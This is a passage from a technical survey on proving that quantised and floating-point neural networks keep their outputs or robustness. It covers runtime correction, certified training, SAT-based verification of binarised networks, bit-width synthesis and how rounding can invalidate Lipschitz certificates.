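| Network | 8 bits: agreed, certified | 12 bits: agreed, certified | Saving from 8 bits | Saving from 12 bits |
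|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 × 50 | 98.7%, 64.1% | 99.9%, 96.3% | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |
| Credit, 2 × 50 | 99.8%, 80.8% | 99.99%, 99.0% | 6.2 times | 3.9 times |
| Digits, 2 × 50 | 98.7%, 14.0% | 99.9%, 91.0% | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Digits, convolutional | 99.0%, 15.0% | 99.9%, 94.9% | 3.0 times | 3.6 times |

On the first digit network, the 8-bit version disagreed with the original on 1.3% of images, but the check sent 86% of images to correction. Starting at 12 bits took less computation, since the 8-bit run was usually wasted. The programs for this network took 0.4 hours on average, so most must have finished well within the time limit, and a lack of solving time does not explain the loose bound. The bound is probably loose partly because the property covers every possible arrangement of grey pixels, so the input that sets the bound need not look like a digit.

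Because the guarantee covers every input, it does not depend on the test data and still holds for images with snow, blur or noise added. The overhead of correction was about the same on those images as on clean ones.

On average across starting precisions and ways of quantising, the first method reduced the cost by a factor of 3.8 with guaranteed agreement, and the ensemble reduced it by a factor of 4.1 with 99.994% consistency on the test sets. The consistency figure counts inputs on which any member passed its own check. In one 12-bit ensemble, for example, the first network passed its check on 95.8% of the inputs, and the certificates for the other 4.2% refer to other original networks.

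Cost here means the square of the number of bits, summed over the networks that ran. It doesn't measure time or energy, and it leaves out memory, which is often the reason for quantising. Storing versions at 8, 12, 16 and 32 bits takes 68 bits per weight, more than twice as much as the 32-bit original alone.

### Flight paths

Small disagreements matter more when a network's output affects its next input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained five small networks, each with two hidden layers of 25 neurons, to imitate the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. They ran 10,000 simulated encounters of 300 seconds, with one steering decision per second. One changed decision alters the aircraft's path, and therefore every later input.

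In all the simulations, the corrected system followed exactly the same paths as the original networks, with about a sixth of the computation. The paths must match if the guarantee holds, because the same decision at each step leads to the same next input. Each second, the system chose its starting precision based on the previous second's confidence, which avoided some failed attempts at low precision.

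With the plain quantised networks, the aircraft strayed from the original paths by an average of 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 72,104 feet at 8 bits and 1,295,527 feet at 4 bits. These figures are probably sums over all the time steps, which would make the 4-bit average about 4,300 feet per step. The 4-bit figure can't be a distance at one moment, since two aircraft would each have to fly at nearly 1,500 miles per hour in opposite directions to get that far apart in 300 seconds. In the paper's illustrated encounter, the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other with the 4-bit networks. With the 8-bit networks they took a different path from the original but kept a safe distance, and with the 12-bit and 16-bit networks they took the original path.

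### Agreement, robustness and correctness

A system that always outputs the same class as the original network also makes the same mistakes. If a small change to an image causes the original to misclassify it, the corrected system misclassifies it too.

Agreement on every input makes robustness proofs easy to carry over. If a verifier proves that the original network is robust in some region, the corrected system returns the same class throughout that region, without any comparison of margins with error bounds. This applies only to the first correction method as a whole, including its fallbacks. The 8-bit network inside it may still change class within the region.

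The proof also treats the original as a real-valued network, but the device and the fallback run it in floating point, which introduces rounding. The sums inside the quantised networks are in floating point too. If two scores differ by no more than this rounding error, they could come out in a different order from the one in the proof. Gurobi computes the bounds with the numerical tolerances described earlier, and at 16 bits some of the bounds are as small as 0.003.

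Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe their work as the first formal guarantee of this kind. *CEG4N* had already combined a verifier that guarantees an unchanged output with a search for a low-bit quantisation that passes it. CoMPAQt instead accepts the quantisation it is given and handles the doubtful inputs at run time.

The gap between real and machine arithmetic is simpler to avoid when a network has very few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds the inputs to a grid and runs the actual implementation on every grid point. Two 8-bit inputs give 65,536 combinations, which are easy to test. Five give about 1.1 trillion, so a five-input system like ACAS Xu would need a coarser grid.

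### Proofs about the next token

A language model also ends with an argmax. Under greedy decoding, it picks the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A changed token becomes part of the input for every later token, as in the flight simulations. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives the exact margin test for this case: the chosen token changes only if another token's score increases relative to its score by at least the original gap between them.

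A method that needs an hour per class for 100 hidden neurons is far from able to prove that this never happens for any prompt. The proofs from 2026 restrict the inputs instead. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, trained an adapter that makes a 0.8-billion-parameter model do arithmetic one step at a time. At each step the model sees only three cells of a worksheet, so there are 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand tested all of them in 16-bit floating point on the laptop that would run the model. The right token scored highest every time, by at least 3.02 points. Since any calculation is a sequence of these steps, the model is exact on numbers of any length, provided the ordinary code that moves the view is correct.

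The result also holds under small numerical changes. By the margin test, which Mohsenvand proved in Lean, a proof checker, the top token stays the same if every score moves by less than 1.51, half the smallest margin. Processing several inputs at once changes the rounding, but no score moved by more than 1.09 in the batches tested. This limit has not been proved for every possible batch. In an earlier version of the adapter, rounding to 4 bits moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, so the certificate for the 16-bit model does not cover a 4-bit one.

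Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, use margins to prove that certain changes to the weights of GPT-2, an older language model, cannot alter its predictions on a fixed list of 23,735 contexts. For each token's score, they add up the most that the permitted changes could contribute. If the totals for the highest-scoring token and a rival together are less than the gap between their scores in every context, no combination of changes can reverse their order. With this method, they show that 50,623 one-bit weights in the output layer can change sign in any combination without altering any of these predictions.

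This proof about argmax compares the quantised model with edited copies of itself, not with the original, and covers only the listed contexts. For two newer models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, Eamaz and Soltanalian give a statistical bound. The permitted edits to the 7-billion-parameter model could change a prediction in 4 of 8,192 fresh text samples, which puts the probability that they could do so on new text below 0.22% at about 98% confidence. Like the certificate from Li and colleagues for compressed networks, this bound allows rare failures.

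### Measured agreement in larger models

The other evidence for large models is mostly agreement rates, which vary widely. Much of it concerns the cache where a model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens it has already read. Eamaz and Soltanalian measured how often GPT-2 chose the same token after they rounded the numbers in this cache.

| Keys | Values | Same token as with a 16-bit cache |
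|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 bits | 99.2% |
| 8 bits | 4 bits | 95.8% |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 85.1% |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 84.4% |

The middle two rows use the same amount of memory, so it matters which half gets the extra bits. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports much lower agreement for another model, where an 8-bit floating-point cache changed about 40% of tokens and 4-bit weights changed 42.8%. The proposed explanation is that the top two tokens are often only 1 to 3 points apart in mathematics and code. Once the error reaches that size, the choice between them is close to random, whatever caused the error.

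Even switching between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, can change the output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that 49% to 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats, depending on the model and task. In one set of 59 diverging answers, 30 had an exact tie between the top two scores in BF16.

Du and colleagues' remedy resembles CoMPAQt's first correction method. When the top two scores are less than 0.001 apart, which happens in about 1% of steps, the system recomputes the output layer at 32 bits. This raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics processor and added less than 4% to the running time. But they chose the threshold by experiment, so a larger gap does not guarantee the same answer. The benefit disappeared when the system processed eight or more prompts together, and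 almost disappeared when every linear layer used 8-bit numbers, because most of the error then came from earlier layers.

Some systems compute proven error bounds while a large model is running, but for a part of the calculation well before the argmax. The system in Calver's *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) keeps a compressed cache on the graphics processor and the 16-bit original in ordinary memory. It bounds the error in each attention step, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, and can go back to the original if the bound is too large. Calver says that this does not guarantee the model's final output.

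*WitCert* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that gap can be, using a similar method to bound how far an 8-bit cache can shift the attention weights. In 1,000 runs where a model with 7 billion parameters generated text freely and 1,000 runs on fixed text, the true shift never exceeded the bound in about 100 million checks. Yet 62.9% of the freely generated texts differed from those the model produced with a 16-bit cache, and half of these had diverged by about the 22nd token. To guarantee the same token, a method would have to carry these bounds through all the remaining layers and compare the result with the difference between the top two scores.

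## Training and quantising networks so that proofs succeed

The verifiers described so far analyse a finished network, and they often fail because their bounds are too wide, even if the network is robust. A developer can avoid some of these failures by training the network so that its bounds are narrow, or by choosing bit widths that preserve an existing proof. Lechner and colleagues introduced quantisation-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), the first such training method for networks quantised to more than one bit.

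### A loss built from worst cases

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. QA-IBP computes this loss for a whole region around each training image. It lets every pixel vary by up to ε and passes the intervals through every layer, including the rounding and the clamps. If l is the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and uᵢ the highest they allow for rival i, the loss is

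L = Σ max(0, uᵢ − l),

where the sum runs over the rivals. Suppose the correct class scores at least 30 and three rivals score at most 25, 36 and 33. The loss is then 0 + 6 + 3 = 9. Training can reduce it by moving the scores apart or by making the intervals narrower. A loss of zero is not quite a proof, because it allows a tie between l and some uᵢ, and the robustness test requires l to be strictly greater.

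To reduce the loss, training uses its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Rounding makes this gradient zero almost everywhere, so QA-IBP uses the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity function, with a slope of 1, but only when computing the gradient. EQV's search for counterexamples uses the same estimator. QA-IBP also keeps an unrounded copy of each weight, which accumulates small updates until the rounded weight changes. With a weight step of 1/64 and updates of about 0.0001, moving a weight by one step takes roughly 150 updates in the same direction.

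The substitute gradient is wrong for the network that runs, but it affects only the weights that training produces. The verifier treats those weights as fixed and passes intervals through the actual rounding, so its proofs do not use the gradient. A bad substitute can therefore produce a network for which proofs succeed on few images, but it cannot make a false property provable.

### Splitting the region until one input is left

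Lechner and colleagues also turned interval analysis into a verification procedure that they prove complete. It keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole region around the image, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute the output intervals.
2. If they prove that the class cannot change, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, search the box for a counterexample with a gradient method, and stop if one turns up.
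4. If the search finds nothing, split the box in two along the pixel with the widest range and put both halves on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust. In real arithmetic the splitting could go on forever, since any box can be split again. Here it must end, because each box holds finitely many integer inputs and each half holds fewer than the whole. When a box holds only one input, the output scores are exact, so the network's class there is certain.

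The printed procedure can get stuck when scores tie. Suppose a box contains only one input, and the original class ties with a later one on it. The tie rule picks the original class, so the input is not a counterexample, but the test in step 2 fails because it requires a strict lead. The procedure would then have to split a single input, which is impossible. Applying the tie rule to boxes with one input fixes this.

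The finite grid also makes some robust networks possible that real arithmetic rules out. A continuous function cannot switch class exactly where two regions touch, but on a grid there is nothing between neighbouring inputs. Lechner and colleagues prove that a quantised network can be robust around every point of any one-dimensional dataset whose points are far enough apart for their regions not to overlap. The idea is to build a spike for each input a. For example,

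ReLU(z − a + 1) − 2·ReLU(z − a) + ReLU(z − a − 1)

is 1 at z = a and 0 at every other integer. (The formula in the paper is 0 at every integer, but this one repairs the proof.) Such a network is a lookup table, so the theorem does not show that training can find useful robust networks.

### Verified accuracy on three datasets

Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit networks for the MNIST digits and the Fashion-MNIST clothing images. Both networks had two fully connected layers, but the digit network had five convolutional layers and the clothing network had three. Training took 5 million steps on one graphics processor while ε rose gradually from 0 to 4 grey levels. The verifier had 20 seconds per test image. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust.

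| Method | Digits: clean, radius 1, radius 4 | Clothing: clean, radius 1, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1%, 92%, 0% | 85.6%, 44%, 0% |
| Encoding of Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1%, 99%, 53% | 85.6%, 76%, 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2%, 98.8%, 95.6% | 86.3%, 80.0%, 59.8% |

The older results in this comparison are for smaller 6-bit networks without robust training, and the 99% comes from a subset of the test images. The 53% also depends more on the solver than on the network, since Henzinger and colleagues' tool reached a verdict on only 54 of the digit images at radius 4. The table shows that robust training makes proofs feasible for much larger networks, but not how much each difference contributes to the gain.

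The splitting step contributed very little. At radius 4, it reduced the share of undecided images from 3.51% to 3.47% for digits and from 19.23% to 18.51% for clothing, settling about 4 and 72 more images out of 10,000. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once can produce 2^784 boxes, so 20 seconds covers a negligible part of the search. In practice, an image is provable if the first interval pass gives tight enough bounds, which is the aim of the training.

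The CIFAR-10 photographs exposed the method's main weakness. The results depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Verified, radius 1 | Verified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Larger networks behaved like the last row on all three datasets. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to the clamps. In the CIFAR-10 network, activations run from 0 to 15.94. If a neuron's interval is [−3, 20] before clamping, it becomes [0, 15.94], and small changes to the weights move neither end, so the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator does not help because it replaces only the slope of rounding. The neuron may stay well within the range on ordinary images, so the network can still learn to classify while its intervals get no training signal.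 Lechner and colleagues suggest formats whose range adapts to the intervals.

### Training for rounding that comes later

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, a method that searches for the small change to the weights that increases the loss most, then reduces the loss at the changed weights. CACTUS does not round during training, but rounding to the nearest step moves each weight by at most half a step, so a large enough search range includes it. The search is approximate, so here too the guarantee has to come from a verifier after training.

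They compared CACTUS with their own reproduction of QA-IBP and with SABR, which trains real-valued networks and ignores quantisation. Each table cell gives clean and verified accuracy. Radii for digit images are fractions of the full pixel range, and radii for photographs are in grey levels.

| Task | SABR before rounding | SABR, 8 bits | QA-IBP, 8 bits | CACTUS, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.2%, 98.2% | 93.5%, 56.1% | 99.1%, 95.2% | 98.5%, 95.6% |
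| Digits, 0.3 | 98.8%, 93.4% | 88.3%, 15.2% | 95.7%, 91.2% | 96.1%, 92.0% |
| Photographs, 2 | 79.2%, 62.8% | 68.3%, 17.9% | 64.5%, 56.9% | 71.2%, 58.3% |
| Photographs, 8 | 52.4%, 35.1% | 42.2%, 1.1% | 32.6%, 20.8% | 49.4%, 28.8% |

CACTUS beats QA-IBP by less than a percentage point on digits and by 8 points of verified accuracy on the hardest task. The reproduction of QA-IBP does much better on photographs than the original, so the collapse that Lechner and colleagues saw was not inevitable.

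SABR's results after rounding look too bad to be typical. Rounding its first digit network to 16-bit floating point cut verified accuracy from 98.2% to 81.1%, although this format normally changes a weight by at most about one part in 2,000. Something else in the setup may have weakened this baseline. The verified figures may also not cover rounded activations, because the training allows only for changes to weights and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, normally analyses real arithmetic.

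For real-valued networks, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that all recent leading certified training methods are based on interval propagation.

### A neuron that counts

Binarised networks are the extreme case of quantisation. Their weights are −1 or 1 and each neuron outputs 0 or 1, so a single threshold serves as both rounding and activation. Before the threshold, batch normalisation rescales the weighted sum s. It subtracts the mean of s over the training data, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β. After training, these steps reduce to ks + b with fixed k and b, and the neuron outputs 1 if ks + b ≥ 0.

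Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, turn this test into a count. An input agrees with its weight if it is 1 and the weight is 1, or if it is 0 and the weight is −1. If A inputs agree and n of the weights are negative, then s = A − n. For positive k, the neuron is on when

A ≥ n − b/k,

and since A is an integer, the right-hand side can be rounded up. If k is negative, the inequality reverses and the right-hand side is rounded down.

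For example, suppose a neuron has weights 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and its weighted sum has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. With batch-normalisation parameters γ = 1 and β = 0.2, the scale is k = 1/2 = 0.5 and the offset is b = 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.4. The neuron is therefore on when the weighted sum is at least 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Adding 2 for the two negative weights gives a threshold of 2.8, so at least three inputs must match the signs of their weights (1 for a positive weight, 0 for a negative one).

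| Inputs | Weighted sum | After batch normalisation | Inputs that agree | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |

The count is exact, so a solver needs no tolerance at the threshold. If a device computes batch normalisation in floating point and the threshold is extremely close to an integer, its result could differ from the solver's. Storing the integer threshold on the device prevents this.

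*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) extends the idea to activations with more levels. It encodes an activation with the five levels −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 as four Booleans, each recording whether the value has reached one of four thresholds. Each neuron then needs four counting tests on the same inputs. Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó tried this on 20 digit images at three radii. The solver found a counterexample in every case but one, which timed out, so the experiment does not show how well the method proves robustness.

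### Solving the counts

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. It guesses a variable's value, works out what follows, and when it reaches a contradiction, records the combination of guesses that caused it so that it never repeats that combination. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether any input makes a binarised network output a given class is NP-complete, so the search can be slow in the worst case.

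Standard solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold. "At least three of five inputs agree" needs ten clauses, one for every set of three inputs. "At least 50 of 100" would need about 10^29. With extra variables, the number of clauses is proportional to the number of inputs times the threshold, but a network has many neurons that each need a condition like this.

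Jia and Rinard built a solver, MiniSatCS, that handles counts directly by keeping a running total of the known inputs to each neuron. In the worked example, three agreeing inputs turn the neuron on and three disagreeing ones turn it off. If the neuron must be on and two inputs already disagree, the other three must agree. On one digit-recognition network, MiniSatCS took an average of 0.66 seconds per image, while the solver it extends took 226 seconds on the clause version.

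Yang and colleagues later built a solver about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. On 960 robustness problems, their solver took at most 75 seconds, while MiniSatCS took up to 309. Unlike MiniSatCS, it also produces proofs. Their proof checker confirmed 124 of 125 robustness verdicts, compared with 77 with ordinary clauses.

### Training a network to suit the solver

Much of the speed in Jia and Rinard's experiments came from changing the networks. Setting weights to zero shortens the counts. Convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions, so each one appears in many counts. The usual method, which removes small weights, left these layers dense, removing only 16% and 40% of their weights in one digit network. Training a separate on-off mask for the weights instead removed about 90% in both layers, with a similar total for the whole network.

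Training for larger networks also included a penalty on thresholds above 5. A neuron that turns off once more than 3 of its 100 inputs are true is easy to predict after a few guesses, while one with a threshold of 50 may stay undecided until most inputs are known. The times below are averages over 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Change | Time per image: before, after | Clean accuracy: before, after |
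|---|---|---|
| Trained mask, small digit network | 756 s, 0.002 s | 97.6%, 97.4% |
| Low thresholds, large digit network | 2,443 s, 0.005 s | 98.9%, 96.3% |
| Low thresholds, large photograph network | 206 s, 0.009 s | 53.9%, 35.2% |

The mask barely reduces accuracy, but low thresholds reduce it substantially on photographs, because a neuron that is easy to predict carries little information about the image.

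Coarsely rounded inputs also make proofs easier. Jia and Rinard rounded the digit pixels, which run from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.61. A change of up to 0.3 in either direction covers a range of 0.6, which is smaller than one step, so each pixel can take at most two values and the solver needs at most one Boolean variable for it. A black pixel cannot change, because 0.3 still rounds to 0. Part of the measured robustness therefore comes from discarding shades of grey, which suits handwritten digits better than most images.

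Unlike proofs, training for robustness depends on the substitute gradient, because it uses gradient attacks to generate difficult examples. A poor substitute makes these attacks weak. With the usual substitute for the two-way decision, one network that classifies photographs kept the right class on 22.8% of images under attack, but the exact verifier showed that only 11.1% were robust. Jia and Rinard adjusted the substitute during training to make the attacks as strong as possible, and added counterexamples from the verifier for images on which the attack failed. Accuracy under attack rose to 26.4%, and the share of images verified as robust rose to 22.6%.

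They compared their networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same shapes, verified with MILP. In each case, the table gives the version with the higher verified accuracy. The times include building the formula or program.

| Task | Binarised: clean, verified, time | Real-valued: clean, verified, time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.5%, 91.7%, 0.11 s | 99.0%, 95.6%, 157 s |
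| Digits, 0.3 | 96.4%, 77.6%, 0.12 s | 97.3%, 80.7%, 7 s |
| Photographs, 2 | 47.4%, 30.5%, 0.18 s | 61.1%, 45.9%, 66 s |
| Photographs, 8 | 35.0%, 22.6%, 0.18 s | 40.5%, 20.3%, 61 s |

Jia and Rinard describe the binarised network's verified accuracy as comparable in most cases. It is comparable on three of the four tasks, but 15 percentage points lower on photographs at radius 2.

### Choosing bit widths that preserve a proof

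Training is not always possible, for instance when the developer has only a finished network. *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Quadapter, which takes a real-valued network with a proven property and looks for a small bit width for each layer such that the property still holds.

The tool first works backwards from the output, computing a safe region for each hidden layer. This is a set of values from which the rest of the original network is certain to give an acceptable output. It builds each region by widening all the bounds on the layer's values by a common factor. A MILP finds the smallest factor at which some value in the widened region would lead outside the next layer's safe region, and the tool uses a slightly smaller one.

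Quadapter then works forwards from the first layer. It rounds the layer's weights to one fractional bit, bounds the layer's outputs, and checks that they stay in the safe region. If they do not, it adds a bit and repeats the check, up to 16 bits. Once a width passes, it moves on to the next layer. Suppose a layer computes 0.7x for x between 3 and 4, which gives values from 2.1 to 2.8, and the safe region is [1.75, 3.15]. With one fractional bit, 0.7 becomes 0.5, and the output range [1.5, 2] falls partly outside the region. With two, 0.7 becomes 0.75, and the range [2.25, 3] fits. The later layers can stay unrounded during this check because the safe region was computed using their unrounded weights.

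Each network was tested on 250 tasks. Each task paired one image with one radius from 1 to 5 at which DeepPoly could prove the original network robust.

| Hidden layers | Average bits per layer, digits | Digits: solved, accuracy before and after | Clothing: solved, accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 6, 3 | 250, 97.8%, 95.6% | 250, 87.9%, 78.5% |
| 2 × 100 | 8, 6, 3 | 248, 97.6%, 94.1% | 249, 88.5%, 79.4% |
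| 3 × 100 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 175, 97.4%, 95.5% | 180, 87.2%, 74.2% |
| 2 × 512 | 8, 6, 3 | 228, 98.2%, 94.5% | 221, 88.7%, 76.0% |

Early layers need more bits because the safe regions shrink as the tool works backwards. In the networks with three hidden layers, these regions sometimes became too small for any bit width to pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried allowing a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer to leave the safe region, which is still sound because the check on the final output remains strict. With this change, the tool solved 208 digit tasks and 222 clothing tasks for those networks, and clothing accuracy after rounding rose to between 83% and 86% across the four networks.

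Each set of bit widths in these tests preserves robustness around only one image. A developer who wants guarantees for a thousand images needs one set that works for all of them. Taking the largest width found for each layer would not guarantee this, because a property can hold at one precision and fail at a higher one, as Giacobbe and colleagues showed. Quadapter can search for a shared set, and does so for a different property, the absence of small trigger patches that force a chosen class, but that guarantee is statistical. It also rounds only weights and biases, so its proofs do not cover integer activations.

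Two other methods choose precision by different criteria. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) uses linear constraints to find the fewest fractional bits for each neuron that keep the numerical error below a chosen limit, and then generates C code. Because the method limits only the error, a guarantee about the class would still need the margin test. *ARQ* (2024) assigns different bit widths to different layers using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority class. This scales to larger networks than the exact methods do, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

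### Provable and robust are not the same

Verified accuracy is only a lower limit on true robustness when the solver leaves some images undecided. On digits at radius 0.3, the larger real-valued network in Jia and Rinard's comparison had a verified accuracy of 59.6%, and the solver timed out on another 24.1% of images, so its true robustness lies between 59.6% and 83.7%. The binarised network of the same shape had no timeouts, so its true robustness is its verified accuracy of 77.6%. The real-valued network could therefore be more robust, even though its verified accuracy is 18 points lower.

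Attack tests can rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. Jia and Rinard trained one small binarised digit network against changes of 0.1 and another against changes of 0.3, then tested both at 0.1. Under attack, the first network scored 93.5% and the second 91.7%, but exact verification gave the first a robust accuracy of 89.3% and the second 90.2%. The second network's slightly higher proven robustness came with lower accuracy on unmodified images, at 94.3% compared with 97.4%.

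## Certificates for networks that run in floating point

Rounding also affects unquantised networks. Most networks run in floating point, including the original network that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's correction method falls back on, but most robustness proofs assume real arithmetic. Each rounding error is far smaller than in an 8-bit integer network, but there are many more of them, because a floating-point layer can round after every multiplication and addition. An integer layer adds up its products exactly and rounds each result once.

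### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number is an integer with a fixed number of bits, multiplied by a power of two. The integer has 11 significant bits in float16, 24 in the common float32 format and 53 in float64. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In float32 it is about 0.0000001 just above 1, and 2 just above 16.8 million. Rounding to the nearest number therefore causes a relative error of at most 2^−24 in float32 (about 6 × 10^−8) and 2^−11 in float16 (about 0.0005). In fixed point, the absolute error can reach half a step whatever the size of the number.

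Adding a small number to a large one in floating point can leave the large one unchanged. Just above 2^53, float64 can represent only even integers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Szász (2025) uses this to show that the order of additions can change a sum.

| Order | Result in float64 | Interval computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

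In the second row, the two ones are added together before the large number is added, so the result is exact. The last column gives the bounds that a verifier gets if it rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. This covers the verifier's own rounding errors, but the second interval does not contain 2^53, the result on a device that adds in the order shown in the first row. CPUs and GPUs may well use different orders for the same layer.

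Rounding can also break seemingly obvious properties. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic. In float32, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The denominator for the larger input rounds up, so its increase lowers the quotient by more than the increase in the numerator raises it.

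### Proofs that fail after deployment

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, shows that a proof about a full-precision model need not hold for the deployed model. They report that none of the existing neural network verifiers was sound for floating-point execution. The tests used networks whose behaviour depended on the environment, such as the precision or the order of additions, so a property could hold in the verifier's environment and fail in the one where the network ran. Because these networks were built to expose the problem, the results show that a verifier can be wrong, but not that it often is on ordinary networks.

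Szász therefore proposes verifying the network in the environment where it will be deployed. That is hard if the developer does not know which processor or library will run the network. A certifier from 2026 instead bounds the rounding error for every possible order of additions at once.

### Margin greater than Lipschitz constant times ε

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a simple check in real arithmetic. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. A Lipschitz constant L for the margin means that if two inputs are a distance d apart, their margins differ by at most Ld. An input x is therefore robust at radius ε if, for every rival class, its margin m(x) satisfies

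m(x) > Lε.

For example, with L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so an input with a margin of 2 passes.

The constant L comes from the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms limits how far their final output can move relative to the input. Multiplying that product by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of output weights gives L. This calculation is done once per network, and each image then needs only one run of the network and a few comparisons.

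A spectral norm that is too low would make the check unsound, so the certifier needs an upper bound. One such bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. But Murray found that simple bounds of this kind were 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer, which would inflate L by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10 across all the layers. Gram iteration tightens the bound by repeatedly multiplying the matrix's transpose by the matrix. Each step squares the spectral norm, so the certifier can take the Frobenius norm of the result and undo the squaring with square roots.

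A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2 has a spectral norm of 3, and its Frobenius norm gives an upper bound of √13, or 3.61. Squaring the matrix gives entries 9 and 4, and the bound becomes the square root of √97, or 3.14. Squaring again gives 81 and 16 and a bound of 3.01. The bound approaches 3 because the largest entry dominates more with each squaring.

### Certificates that rounding refutes

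Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can invalidate proofs from complete verifiers, whose answers leave no room for error. A Lipschitz certifier is much more conservative, because the Lipschitz constant L is a worst case over all inputs and usually overstates how much the margin can fall. This overestimate might have been large enough to cover the rounding error.

Murray tested an earlier certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which has a machine-checked correctness proof and uses exact fractions, so its arithmetic never rounds. The networks ran in float32 and classified digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, a search collected 30 pairs of inputs in which the certifier declared the first input robust. The second input was within the certified radius of the first, but the network gave it a different class.

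On these ordinary networks, the radii were only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 in float32. They depend on the precision of the format, ranging from 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 in float16 and from 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 in float64. Two different images with 8-bit pixels are at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. This is about 2,000 times the largest float32 radius, so no such pair in float32 can consist of two ordinary image files.

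A second search, using only 8-bit images and the standard radii (0.3 for digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for photographs), found no false certificates on the ordinary networks. A certificate can be refuted only if the rounding errors in the two margins together exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which Lε overstates the fall in the margin. In float32 these errors are normally much too small.

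The real-valued check does not account for the size of the rounding errors. Murray altered each network so that its rounding errors grew by several orders of magnitude (a factor of about a million for the digit network), while its real-valued behaviour stayed almost the same. The altered digit network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original.

| Altered network | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share |
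|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| Photographs | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples. Exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. An attacker who supplies the weights could therefore obtain false certificates for ordinary images, while a developer who trains a network normally is unlikely to get any at these radii in float32.

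### Why a larger constant does not help

A floating-point network generally has no Lipschitz constant of its own, so the certificate can't be repaired by computing one. Rounding can make the network's output jump by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

Suppose a network computes 1 + x in float32. The exact function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If x is 2^−24, the exact sum lies halfway between 1 and the next float32 number, 1 + 2^−23, and the sum rounds to 1. For any larger x below 3 × 2^−24, the result is 1 + 2^−23. Moving x by d across this threshold changes the output by 2^−23, so the ratio of output change to input change is 2^−23/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks.

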